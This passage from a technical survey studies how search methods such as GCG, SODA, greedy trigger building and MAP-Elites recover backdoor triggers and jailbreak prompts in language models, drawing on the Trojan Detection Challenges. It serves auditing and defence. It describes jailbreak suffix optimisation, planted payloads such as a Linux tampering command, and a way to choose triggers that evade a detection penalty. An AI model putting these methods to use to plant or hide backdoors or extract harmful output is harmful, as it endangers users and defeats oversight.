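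*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how good the gradient's guesses are by searching for inputs that strongly activate particular features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and recording where the gradient had ranked each helpful swap. Among the top 1,024 tokens, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common at the better ranks. The gradient is therefore a weak guide, though better than no guide. It was especially poor for punctuation and formatting tokens, which often ranked near the bottom even when they helped. This might make the colon in "Quartz ledger:" hard to find.

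Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on jailbreaks of four open models. They gave every method the same limit on computation, roughly what one original GCG run uses, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. HotFlip came last by a wide margin, which suggests that testing swaps matters a lot. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and PAL, a variant that samples swaps slightly differently, averaged about 3. When they replaced PAL's gradient with random numbers, its average rank worsened only to about 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from GCG's.

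Random proposals probably did so well because many different strings can jailbreak a model. At most steps, a few hundred random swaps will include some that lower the loss. But if only one token in 50,000 fits each slot of a trigger, random proposals will rarely include it, and the search will depend much more on whatever information the gradient provides.

### Searching between the tokens

Another approach avoids jumps by postponing the choice of tokens. It adjusts the embeddings directly in small steps, for which the gradient is reliable, and then rounds each embedding to the nearest real token.

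The rounding often undoes the progress. Almost every point in the embedding space lies between tokens, and the tokens near a point with very low loss may all have higher loss. A method called PEZ tries to prevent this by computing each gradient at the nearest real tokens and then applying it to the unrounded embeddings. Another method, GBDA, gives each slot a probability distribution over the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities.

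Zou and colleagues tested PEZ and GBDA on two chat models, trying to make each model output 100 harmful strings word for word. Both methods failed on every string, while GCG succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison three years later, continuous methods like these still did worse than GCG and its variants. They do better on some other problems, because how much small steps help depends on what the score measures.

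### How the score can hide a slope

Consider a three-token trigger, and let $m$ be the number of its tokens that a phrase has right. Suppose that the model produces the payload with probability

$$p(m) = \sigma(10(m - 2.5)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose also that the payload sometimes appears for unrelated reasons, with a background probability of 10⁻⁴. The table gives the probability of the payload and its natural logarithm, with and without this background.

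| Correct tokens | Probability | Logarithm | Probability with background | Logarithm with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | −25.0 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ | −9.210 |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | −15.0 | 1.003 × 10⁻⁴ | −9.207 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | −5.0 | 0.0068 | −4.992 |
| 3 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.993 | −0.007 |

An auditor who reads only the model's answers would see an isolated spike, because the payload almost never appears until all three tokens are right. But the logarithm without the background rises with every correct token, by 10 for each of the first two and by 5 for the last.

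On a single question, taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two phrases scores better, so a search with access to the exact probabilities would take the same path with either score. When the search averages over many questions, however, an average of probabilities mostly reflects the few questions where the payload is already most likely, while an average of logarithms counts a tenfold increase equally on every question.

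The background hides most of the slope, so the first correct token raises the logarithm by only 0.003 instead of 10. An irrelevant token that happens to raise the background from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ improves the score about 30 times as much, so the search will choose it over the correct one. Rounding can erase the 0.003 increase entirely. Researchers often run models in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers between 8 and 16 to the nearest 1/128 at best, a step more than twice as large as that increase.

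The gradient helps even less. If one embedding moves smoothly from a wrong token to the right one, $m$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. Without the background, the slope at the start correctly predicts a gain of 10, but with the background it predicts a gain of 0.0000014, about 2,200 times smaller than the actual gain of 0.003. The right token would probably not make the shortlist, so GCG would never measure that gain.

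This trigger now gives its first useful signal only when two tokens are correct at the same time, so an exhaustive search could need billions of tests before the score changes, instead of tens of thousands. The model responds to the trigger in the same way in both cases, and only the background differs.

An auditor has some control over the background through the choice of test questions, and it should help to choose ones on which the payload is very unlikely without the trigger. If the model gives the right answers so much probability that the background is 10⁻⁹, the first correct token raises the logarithm by 5.7, which is easy to detect. The capital-city model gets about 12% of its questions wrong even without the trigger, so some of its questions would be poor choices. Suitable questions are easier to find when the payload is something like a destructive shell command, which a model is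 unlikely to write by chance.

### When the optimizer is at fault

A search can also fail where a better search would succeed on the same objective. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that also uses gradients to shortlist swaps and then tests them. AutoPrompt picks one slot at each step and tests swaps only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all the slots. This change alone raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

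For payloads of several tokens, the way the loss combines the tokens also matters. A model that always picks the most likely next token produces the payload only if every payload token is the most likely one at its position. Suppose the four tokens of a payload have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, so that the last token is the obstacle. Raising the first three to 0.99 lowers the average loss by 0.071, while raising the last one to 0.00125 lowers it by 0.056. A search that minimizes the average would choose the first change, even though it brings the model hardly any closer to producing the payload.

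Straznickas and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge by replacing the average with mellowmax, a function that Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed for a different purpose. If $\ell_j$ is the negative log-probability of the $j$-th payload token, given the tokens before it, then

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_j}\right)$$

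As $\omega$ approaches zero, mellowmax approaches the average of the token losses. As $\omega$ grows, it approaches the largest loss, which belongs to the least likely token. With $\omega = 1$, improving the three easy tokens in the example lowers the loss by only 0.0003, while improving the hard one lowers it by 0.22.

Straznickas and colleagues reported that mellowmax made their search much better at forcing the model to produce the payloads. They note that any unusual loss might have helped, because the organizers had trained the contest models to resist GCG using the ordinary loss. They also recall large gains on Llama-2, which had not had the same training, but give no figures. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried several other changes to the loss for jailbreaks and found no consistent improvement.

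Straznickas and colleagues also found that simple tuning helped: changing GCG's settings from the defaults used by Zou and colleagues cut the average time to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17 on the same kind of processor. An auditor who used the defaults and allowed one minute per payload would probably have given up on many payloads, and might have concluded that the model was safe.

GCG's results also vary by chance, because it draws its swaps at random. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting text, the final scores typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation known for the feature, so the runs had ended in different local optima. The starting text matters too. Model-written text led to a better result than random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Straznickas and colleagues found a much better starting point by accident. When they started the search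 for one payload from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, GCG sometimes succeeded within one to three steps. They could not explain why, but the result suggests that training had placed inputs for different payloads close together. An auditor who knows none of the triggers cannot use this method.

### Recovering an input from the model's output

A search can succeed even when it has to choose among discrete tokens. For example, input inversion, which means working out what someone typed from what the model produced, is sometimes easy, even though it involves the same enormous set of token sequences as a trigger search. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested it on 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens in *GPT, But Backwards*. Their method, SODA, recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly from a model with 33 million weights.

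SODA gives every token in the vocabulary a weight in each slot and feeds the model the weighted blend of their embeddings. It then adjusts the weights by gradient, shrinks them slightly at every step and restarts from time to time. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs, but only 20.0% without the shrinking. Plain embedding search recovered 24.6%, PEZ 14.1% and GCG 11.8%, although the researchers gave GCG a similar amount of computing time. All of these methods used the same model, inputs and score, so the gaps are due to the optimizers.

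The score matters just as much. In this test, SODA could read the probability that the model gave to every token in its vocabulary as the next word. That is a fingerprint of 50,257 numbers, and most changes to the input alter it, so a partly correct input can already look closer to the target. When SODA had only the text of the output to match, its recovery rate fell to 3.6%. Skapars and colleagues varied the amount of information in a separate test on inputs of up to three tokens:

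| What the search could see for each output token | Exact recovery from 1 output token | Exact recovery from 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| The token and the highest probability | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| The 10 highest probabilities | 34.7% | 89.3% |
| All 50,257 probabilities | 99.9% | 94.1% |

SODA's recovery rate, 79.5% overall, also falls steeply as inputs get longer. It recovered nearly every input of up to five tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. On four larger models, it recovered at most 0.3% of ten-token inputs. It must also be given the length in advance or try each length in turn.

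Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens, with recovery rates of 95.7% for sentences like those in the model's training data and 79.5% for random inputs. A penalty for unnatural text raised the first rate to 98.1% but lowered the second to 75.3%. Such a penalty would therefore help an auditor a little if the trigger reads like ordinary English, and hurt a little if it doesn't. Cardoso and colleagues found a larger downside with GCG, which did worse as they strengthened a penalty of this kind.

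SODA recovered six planted triggers, word for word, from a practice model for the 2023 challenge. But for each one, it had the output probabilities that the model produces when the trigger is present. An auditor would have these only if someone had recorded them during an attack. The payload's text alone is much less informative, because many inputs can make the same text likely. A partly correct trigger may also leave the payload's probability unchanged, even if it alters thousands of other probabilities that a search for the payload doesn't use.

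Recovery is easier still from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each position of the text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used the states from the last layer of GPT-2 small. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a search can recover the text one token at a time. Even trying every possible token at each position would take only about 500,000 tests for a ten-token input.

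Their method optimizes an embedding for each position and rounds it once at the end, testing the nearest tokens until one reproduces the hidden state. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many tokens to test, it recovered 97.5%. Some errors came from embeddings that had converged to a very low loss but were closest to the wrong token. Słowikowski and Majewski infer that the loss landscape has flat regions, where moving away from the right token hardly changes the loss. Most errors involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings are close together. Rare words were much easier to recover, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a trigger like "Quartz".

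Search can still succeed despite flat regions. SIPIT, an existing method, rounds to a real token at every step and checks whether that token reproduces the hidden state. On the same 100 texts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. They attribute the remaining gap to how often each method checks real tokens, not to the landscape.

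## Search without gradients

A search can work without gradients if it can score enough real inputs. It then avoids relying on a poor estimate of what a token swap will do, but its success still depends on how triggering inputs are distributed and scored. Random sampling needs triggering inputs to be common, and greedy building needs part of a trigger to work on its own. Evolutionary search needs high-scoring prompts to be a few edits away from other high-scoring prompts. Using a language model to propose prompts works only if the trigger is something the model might plausibly write.

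### Random sampling

Random sampling draws inputs independently and keeps any that produce the payload. Because it ignores neighbors, local optima and deceptiveness have no effect on it. If a share $p$ of the draws triggers the payload, the chance of at least one success in $n$ draws is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one in 10,000 randomly sampled inputs triggers the behavior, 30,000 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But sampling has almost no chance of finding the trigger if it is a single four-token phrase out of 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possibilities.

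The share $p$ also depends on where the draws come from. A sample of teenagers' messages will soon include the Gen-Z slang that triggers some of the ToxScreen models, while random tokens almost never will. An auditor who finds nothing can still use the number of draws to put an upper limit on $p$. Random sampling is the baseline for other methods, which should find more triggers with the same number of tests.

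### Building a trigger one token at a time

Greedy building scores every token in the vocabulary on its own and keeps the best few. It then tries adding every token to each of those, keeps the best few results, and repeats. The first round resembles the vocabulary scan in ToxScreen. The method works only if at least one token of the trigger scores well enough alone to be kept in the first round, and the growing fragment scores well enough to be kept in every later round.

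Greedy building therefore tests directly for epistasis. If a trigger's tokens have an effect only when all of them are present, the first round cannot detect any of them. A successful search shows that part of the trigger gives a signal without the rest. Failure is harder to interpret, because that signal may exist but rank just below the cutoff.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, ran this test on FLAN-T5-small, a Google model that they fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned five copies so that adding the phrase "Tell me seriously." to a negative review made the model label it positive, which worked at least 98% of the time. Their search kept 20 candidates per round and tried each new token in every position, so it could find the last word of the phrase first.

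Among single tokens, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five models. Li and colleagues list the best pairs for three of the models, where "Tell seriously" ranked eighth, fifth and first. They list the best triples for two, where the full phrase ranked second and first.

The search used a blacklist and a penalty against words like "magnificent". Adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes a positive label more likely in any model, with or without a backdoor, so such words can displace the real trigger from the shortlist.

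The successor paper shows how serious this competition is. In *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the basic score for a phrase $z$ is a margin averaged over negative reviews $x$:

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big[\,p(\text{negative} \mid x, z) - p(\text{positive} \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The score runs from 1 to −1, and lower values are closer to the payload. In one poisoned model, "seriously" scores 0.798 and "Tell me seriously" scores −0.988. If the two labels share nearly all the probability, the average chance of a positive label is about 10% with "seriously" and about 99% with "Tell me seriously".

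Most of the effect therefore appears only when "seriously" is combined with the other trigger tokens, a sign of strong epistasis. The single word still scores better than about 97% of the roughly 30,000 tokens, so the trigger is not an isolated spike in the search landscape. But 829 tokens score higher, led by "Effective" at 0.241, so a search that keeps 20 candidates would drop "seriously" immediately. Even the complete trigger ranks only 1,892nd among the three-token candidates, behind phrases such as "MUST seriously rivet". The margin alone is a deceptive score for an auditor who wants to recover the trigger.

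Li and colleagues correct it by looking inside the model. Adding a token to a review shifts the model's activations. The penalty $C(z)$ measures how closely that shift points from negative reviews toward positive ones, as an average cosine similarity. "Effective" has a value of 0.327, since it works by making the review sound positive. The value for "seriously" is only 0.100. The search then minimizes

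$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rises from 830th place to second, and "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th.

$\lambda$ is large enough that a difference of 0.04 in the penalty outweighs any difference in margin between two tokens, which is at most 2. The first round therefore ranks tokens mostly by how they move the activations, and only slightly by how likely they make the payload. The search succeeds because of this partial signal from the activations, which a black-box auditor could not see. The method therefore needs white-box access to build a trigger, even though it needs no gradients.

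Across four models and two classification tasks, the penalized search recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens in each setting (three tokens in each of ten models), compared with between 0 and 15 without the penalty. When Qwen3-4B sorted questions by topic, the penalized search recovered 25 or 30 tokens, depending on how the researchers had labeled the poisoned examples. UAT, which chooses tokens by a gradient estimate like HotFlip's, recovered 8 and 0 in those two cases, and GBDA recovered none. The greedy search was much slower, taking 1,400 minutes on one processor for a smaller model, compared with 75 for UAT and 20 for GBDA.

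### Why longer triggers are harder

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of trigger length. The payload is a long summary in reply to a request for a terse one. The researchers poisoned models with up to 12 billion weights and ran the same greedy search with two scores. One was the added length alone, and the other was the added length minus a penalty for tokens that move the activations toward those of an ordinary request for a long summary.

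| Planted trigger | Trigger tokens recovered with the penalty | Trigger tokens recovered by length alone |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The ranges cover different models and datasets, with ten poisoned models in each setting. The counts appear to be of tokens, as in *CSO-LLM*, so 7 out of 30 may not include even one complete trigger.

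Both scores find a one-token trigger every time, because the search doesn't have to build it from parts. To find a three-token trigger, the search must first keep a fragment that works less well than the whole. In one model trained on "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" lengthened summaries by 221 tokens on average, but 149 other words lengthened them more, including "Expanded", which added 240. The search kept only the top ten words, so it dropped "seriously" unless the score included the penalty, which moved the word up to seventh.

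The length-only search failed on this model even though a partial signal was present. The 221-token signal was also less distinctive than it seems, because the word "table", which ranked 3,479th, still added 200 tokens. When thousands of unrelated words produce payloads of nearly the same length, it is hard to tell from length which of them belongs to a trigger. Length is also a poor sign of poisoning, because the length-only method flagged 7 to 10 of every 10 clean models, while the penalized method flagged 0 to 3.

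When greedy building works, finding three tokens with ten candidates per round takes about as much work as 51 scans of the vocabulary. For the Qwen models, with about 41,000 English tokens to try, that is about 2.1 million phrases out of a possible 6.9 × 10¹³.

An attacker can exploit the penalty, though. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in ten film-review models, and their method detected none of the ten. Both words already point toward a positive label, so the method penalizes them along with the false leads. Choosing such a trigger makes the backdoor less stealthy, because other words of praise also triggered the payload, with a median attack success rate of 42%.

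These results also come from fairly easy cases. The researchers trained the models on the complete phrase and on clean examples, but didn't teach them to ignore fragments of the phrase. Greedy building may well fail on Khilar's model, whose decoys discouraged responses to "Quartz" or "ledger" alone.

### Keeping an archive of different prompts

Greedy building ranks every candidate on one list, so the strongest family of phrases can fill the list and displace the rest. Evolutionary methods can avoid this by comparing each prompt only with others of the same kind. The best-known of these, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best one found for each cell.

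Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used it to search for prompts that get harmful replies from language models. Their grid has 25 × 25 = 625 cells. One axis is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other is how much authority the writer claims. After 100 starting prompts, each of 15,000 steps works as follows:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and alter its prompt, for instance by paraphrasing it, claiming more authority or combining it with another prompt.
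2. Send the new prompt to the target model.
3. Have two judge models rate the reply for ten kinds of harm, and take the highest rating as the score.
4. Have a language model rate the prompt on the two axes, which decides its cell.
5. Store the prompt if the cell is empty or if its score beats the current occupant's.

The search works only if editing a good prompt from one cell fairly often produces a good prompt for another. Hill climbing has a stricter requirement. A mediocre prompt can stay in the archive because it is the best in its cell, and later lead to a better one, so the search can get past a local optimum. But if every phrase except the trigger scores the same, the cells fill with arbitrary prompts and the search amounts to random sampling.

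*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) suggests that diversity helps a search when there are several peaks. The study added separate "species" to an evolutionary search for prompts that draw toxic replies, grouping the prompts mostly by meaning and partly by the replies they drew. The highest toxicity rose from about 0.47 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95th percentile hardly changed (0.31 without species, 0.30 with them), so the gain was all in the extreme cases. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary search had settled on a lower peak, but five runs per method is a small sample.

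### Do failures form basins?

Munshi and colleagues argue that failures are extended regions and not isolated points, and they call these regions "behavioral attraction basins". Their maps count a cell as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5:

| Target model | Filled cells (of 625) | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
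| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

The maps provide little evidence that the claim holds for inputs in general. If it did, it would help auditors, because a search can find a wide region much more easily than a spike.

The main problem is that each cell shows only its worst case. About 15,000 prompts landed in 394 cells for Llama-3-8B, or roughly 38 per cell. Suppose that they were spread evenly and that each had a 7% chance of an unsafe reply, regardless of its position. The share of cells with at least one unsafe prompt would then be

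$$1 - 0.93^{38} \approx 94\%$$

which is the share on the map. Real failures may well cluster, but this map would look much the same if they were scattered at random. Chance in the replies adds to the effect. The target models picked their tokens with some randomness, and an archive that keeps the highest score also keeps the luckiest draws. Averaging the scores of many fresh prompts in each cell would be a better test.

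Closeness on the map also means something different from closeness in a token search. Two prompts share a cell if a language model gives them similar ratings for indirectness and authority, so one could ask about malware and the other about medicine, with few words in common. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of smoothness is not based on the number of token edits. Their basins are adjacent cells with high scores, not sets of starting inputs that lead a search to the same optimum. The maps do not trace search paths, so they cannot show whether a token search would get from one failure to another.

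The results for GPT-OSS-20B don't look smooth even on these axes. Safe and unsafe cells are mixed together, and the paper reports that small changes in a prompt's position can flip the outcome. For GPT-5-Mini, the scores never exceed 0.50, which the paper interprets as a hard limit on how badly the model behaves. The limit may instead come from the scoring. The judges' yes-or-no votes make up half of the score and their probabilities the other half, so a reply that both judges vote safe could not score above 0.50.

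The paper also compares several methods on Llama-3-8B, each with 15,000 queries. In PAIR and TAP, a language model rewrites prompts in light of the replies. The cell counts below follow from the reported coverage percentages:

| Method | Filled cells | Unsafe cells reported |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 33 | 30 |
| GCG | 45 | 173 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 |

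The two figures in the GCG row can't both be correct. The reported coverage of 7.2% is 45 of the 625 cells, and a cell has to be filled to count as unsafe, so at most 45 cells can be unsafe.

Random sampling reached the maximum harm score on this model too, so it would have been enough for an auditor who wanted a single failure. MAP-Elites found a wider variety, but half of its edits deliberately moved prompts along the two axes used to measure variety. Its results on GPT-OSS-20B are stronger evidence in its favor, because it filled fewer cells than PAIR (227 against 395) but found twice as many unsafe ones (146 against 73).

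### Letting a language model propose

A language model can also write the candidate inputs. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag harmful replies. This method found tens of thousands of varied failures, but it is not guaranteed to find every critical one.

Later methods feed the results back to the model that writes the candidates. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to search for the trigger of a poisoned text classifier. The model proposes a pattern, inserts it into clean texts, and revises it based on how the classifier's scores change. In the paper's example, the planted trigger is the meaningless string "cf", and inserting it flips the classifier's scores from about 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0.

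A language model would be unlikely to think of "cf" by itself, but this one had seen the string in the classifier's training data, where 20% of the examples were poisoned. An auditor who has only the finished model gets no such hint. In the paper's main result, retraining the classifiers with the proposed triggers and correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. This shows that the proposals were good enough for repair, but it doesn't measure how well they recovered the actual triggers.

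Feedback did improve the repair. In a test on offensive-language data with a sentence as the trigger, the attack succeeded 8% of the time after repair with the full method, compared with 100% when the rounds of refinement were left out.

A language model can also express triggers that a token search cannot. One planted trigger was the style of the Bible. No fixed string captures that style, but a language model can be told to rewrite text in it. On the offensive-language data, repair reduced the success rate of the attack using this trigger from 85% to 11%.

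### Searching over categories

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, go further and search over descriptions of prompts. One of their categories reads: "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." To score a category $c$, a language model writes many realistic queries that fit it, the target model answers them, and a reward model rates how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The score is roughly the average rating,

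$$F(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim c}\,[f(x)]$$

where $f(x)$ is the rating for a single query $x$. A filter also marks down queries that openly ask for bad behavior, so that the search finds failures an ordinary user might run into.

The target model is unchanged, but the search now moves between sets of attributes, adding, dropping or changing one attribute at each step. Averaging over queries also reduces the effect of incidental wording. If a model behaves badly on a fifth of the queries in a category, a few dozen samples will usually reveal it, even when no edit to any particular query would have led to the bad behavior.

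Rahn and colleagues search this landscape in two ways. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the categories, rewarding it for categories that score well. The second, Query-Category Iteration, keeps a pool of the worst queries found so far and asks a language model what they have in common. It turns the answer into a category, then samples queries from random categories and from versions of the current category with some attributes removed. Removing attributes resembles testing near-miss triggers, since it shows which parts of the description the behavior depends on.

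Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found query categories that led to worse model behavior than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. Query-Category Iteration tended to find them faster. In one failure, a student asked about the future of technology, and the model predicted that AI would rule humanity.

Epistasis appears in this landscape too. A question about technological timelines was far more likely to produce such a prediction when it was in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list. But a search over attributes has far fewer combinations to cover. If a behavior needs three of 1,000 possible attributes, there are about 166 million combinations, compared with 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ways to fill three positions from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

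### Smooth for instructions, not for strings

Zhu and colleagues' work on improving a model's instructions gives some measurements of what such a landscape looks like. In *SAGE*, Zhu and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. For pairs of prompts a distance $d$ apart, they computed half the average squared difference in accuracy:

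$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_d}(a_i - a_j)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the accuracy of prompt $i$ and $P_d$ is the set of pairs at that distance. On a smooth landscape, $\gamma$ starts low and rises slowly. Unlike the usual autocorrelation, $\gamma$ doesn't assume that all groups of prompts share one average accuracy. That assumption fails when each search method produces its own cluster of prompts.

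The fitted curves imply a correlation of $e^{-d/a}$ between the accuracies of two prompts a distance $d$ apart, where a larger $a$ means a smoother landscape. The value of $a$ was 0.174 for the financial-formula task, 0.180 for operating apps and 0.663 for labeling financial terms. At a distance of 0.1, the correlations were 0.56, 0.57 and 0.86, so even on the rugged tasks a search could get some guidance from the accuracy of nearby prompts.

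These figures come from a highly selected set of 58 to 96 prompts per task, all coherent instructions that had entered the search's running pool of the best prompts.

Similarity in meaning can be useless for finding a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", phrases with similar meanings, such as "Quartz tally:", probably won't activate the backdoor.

Averaging over a category doesn't help with such a trigger either. Suppose a search did reach the category "the query begins with a mineral and an accounting term". If there are 500 minerals and 100 accounting terms, all equally likely, one query in 50,000 would contain the right pair. A sample of 100 queries would miss it 99.8% of the time, so the category would look harmless.

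A language model's proposals have probabilities that add up to 1, so making sensible phrases more likely makes other phrases less likely. Suppose the model divides its guesses evenly among 50 plausible tokens at each position. It would then propose a particular four-token trigger of plausible tokens about once in 50⁴ = 6.25 million tries, compared with once in 5.8 × 10¹⁸ for random tokens. It would never propose a trigger with even one implausible token.

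Scanning the vocabulary, by contrast, can find meaningless triggers, because it tests every token whether or not it makes sense. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues also planted "mb", a single token with no relevant meaning, and the penalized search recovered it from at least 8 of 10 models in every setting. But a scan can find a meaningless trigger of several tokens only if one of them gives a signal by itself.

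## When search finds a different trigger from the planted one

The searches described so far look for an input that produces the payload, in the hope that it will be the planted trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the leading teams found inputs that produced nearly every payload but did not recover the planted triggers.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organizers fine-tuned two open Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Each model learned 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. The payload for the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." was a command that tampers with a Linux system. Each trigger was a complete prompt, unlike "Quartz ledger:", which has to work in front of many different questions.

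According to NeurIPS's announcement, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, teams had to find the triggers. They received the weights of the doctored and original models, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They submitted 20 guesses for each of the other 80 payloads, which had 800 triggers in total. In *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) announced the organizers' computing limits: two days on one A100 processor for the smaller model and four for the larger. Two days allow 108 seconds for each of the 1,600 guesses. GCG took longer than that on average with its default settings, so the tuning by Straznickas and colleagues made a real difference.

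The organizers measured elicitation and recovery separately. For elicitation, they ran the model on each guess, always taking the most likely next token, and compared the output with the payload. They called the result the reverse-engineered attack success rate. For recovery, they compared the guesses with the planted triggers and called the result recall. Both comparisons use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many runs of one to four words two texts share. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a payload and $X$ is the set of guesses, then

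$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\, \max_{x \in X}\, \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y)$$

Each planted trigger is matched with the guess most similar to it, and the final figure is an average over all payloads. The ranking used the average of recall and the elicitation rate.

BLEU gives partial credit for ordinary phrases that anyone could write without having seen the model. For example, one guess at the trigger above might be "Putting a chunk of my savings fully into gold coins". Ignoring punctuation, it matches 6 of 10 single words, 4 of 9 pairs, 2 of 8 triples and 1 of 7 runs of four. For texts of equal length, BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0.31.

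Maloyan and colleagues, who also wrote about the contest as entrants, compare the winning entry with several standard methods:

| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, the 2023 auditing method of Jones, Dragan and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

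No team's recall exceeded 17%. Straznickas and colleagues estimate that random inputs score about 14% to 16%, and Maloyan and colleagues give 14% to 17% for random sentences that resemble the known triggers. A recall of 17% therefore doesn't mean that a team found 17% of the triggers, and the winners did about as well at recovery as someone guessing without using the model. Their small edge, if it is real, may come from starting many searches at known triggers, because a search that changes only some of the tokens leaves pieces of ordinary English in place.

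### Why other strings also work

Suppose a prompt is 12 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are then about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ possible prompts. If only one in 10⁴⁰ produced a given payload, about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ prompts would still work, and the organizers would have planted just ten of them. The real share is unknown, but it must be fairly large, because GCG could find a working prompt within seconds. According to Maloyan and colleagues, even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could find one. A search can also make a model with no planted triggers produce a payload, as GCG did with Vicuna-7B.

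Straznickas and colleagues, who entered the 2023 challenge, tried to solve this problem with several changes to the score that were meant to favor the planted triggers, but none worked. The planted triggers were often not even local optima. A search that started from one usually moved to a neighbor with a better score, so even a perfect optimizer would have returned something else.

A successor contest in 2024 used models that write code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), each trigger had to work across many programming requests and could be at most ten tokens long. The organizers again scored both recall and elicitation. The winning team's laboratory, VIPL (2025), attributes the victory to an elicitation rate 12.1% above the runner-up's and does not mention recall in its announcement.

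*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes another 2024 contest, in which planted triggers were harder to beat. The organizers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended in a secret string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". Entrants looked for a suffix that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model rated the answers to 2,300 test questions, giving lower ratings to more harmful answers. The same suffix had to work for all the questions, which ruled out strings that happened to work for only one prompt.

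On four of the five models, no entrant's suffix scored better than the planted trigger. The gap was large on only one of them, where the planted trigger scored −12.0 and the best entry −7.0. On the other three, the best entry came within 0.25 points of the planted trigger.

The fifth model's planted trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice". Krystof Mitka recovered it exactly by comparing the weights of the five models, and it scored −5.18. Two other teams found strings that scored better, at −6.02 and −7.09. (Rando and colleagues count only one entry that beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows both.) The string that scored −7.09 shares no tokens with the planted trigger. An auditor who ranked these three strings by score would have put the planted trigger last.

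### Recovery in ToxScreen

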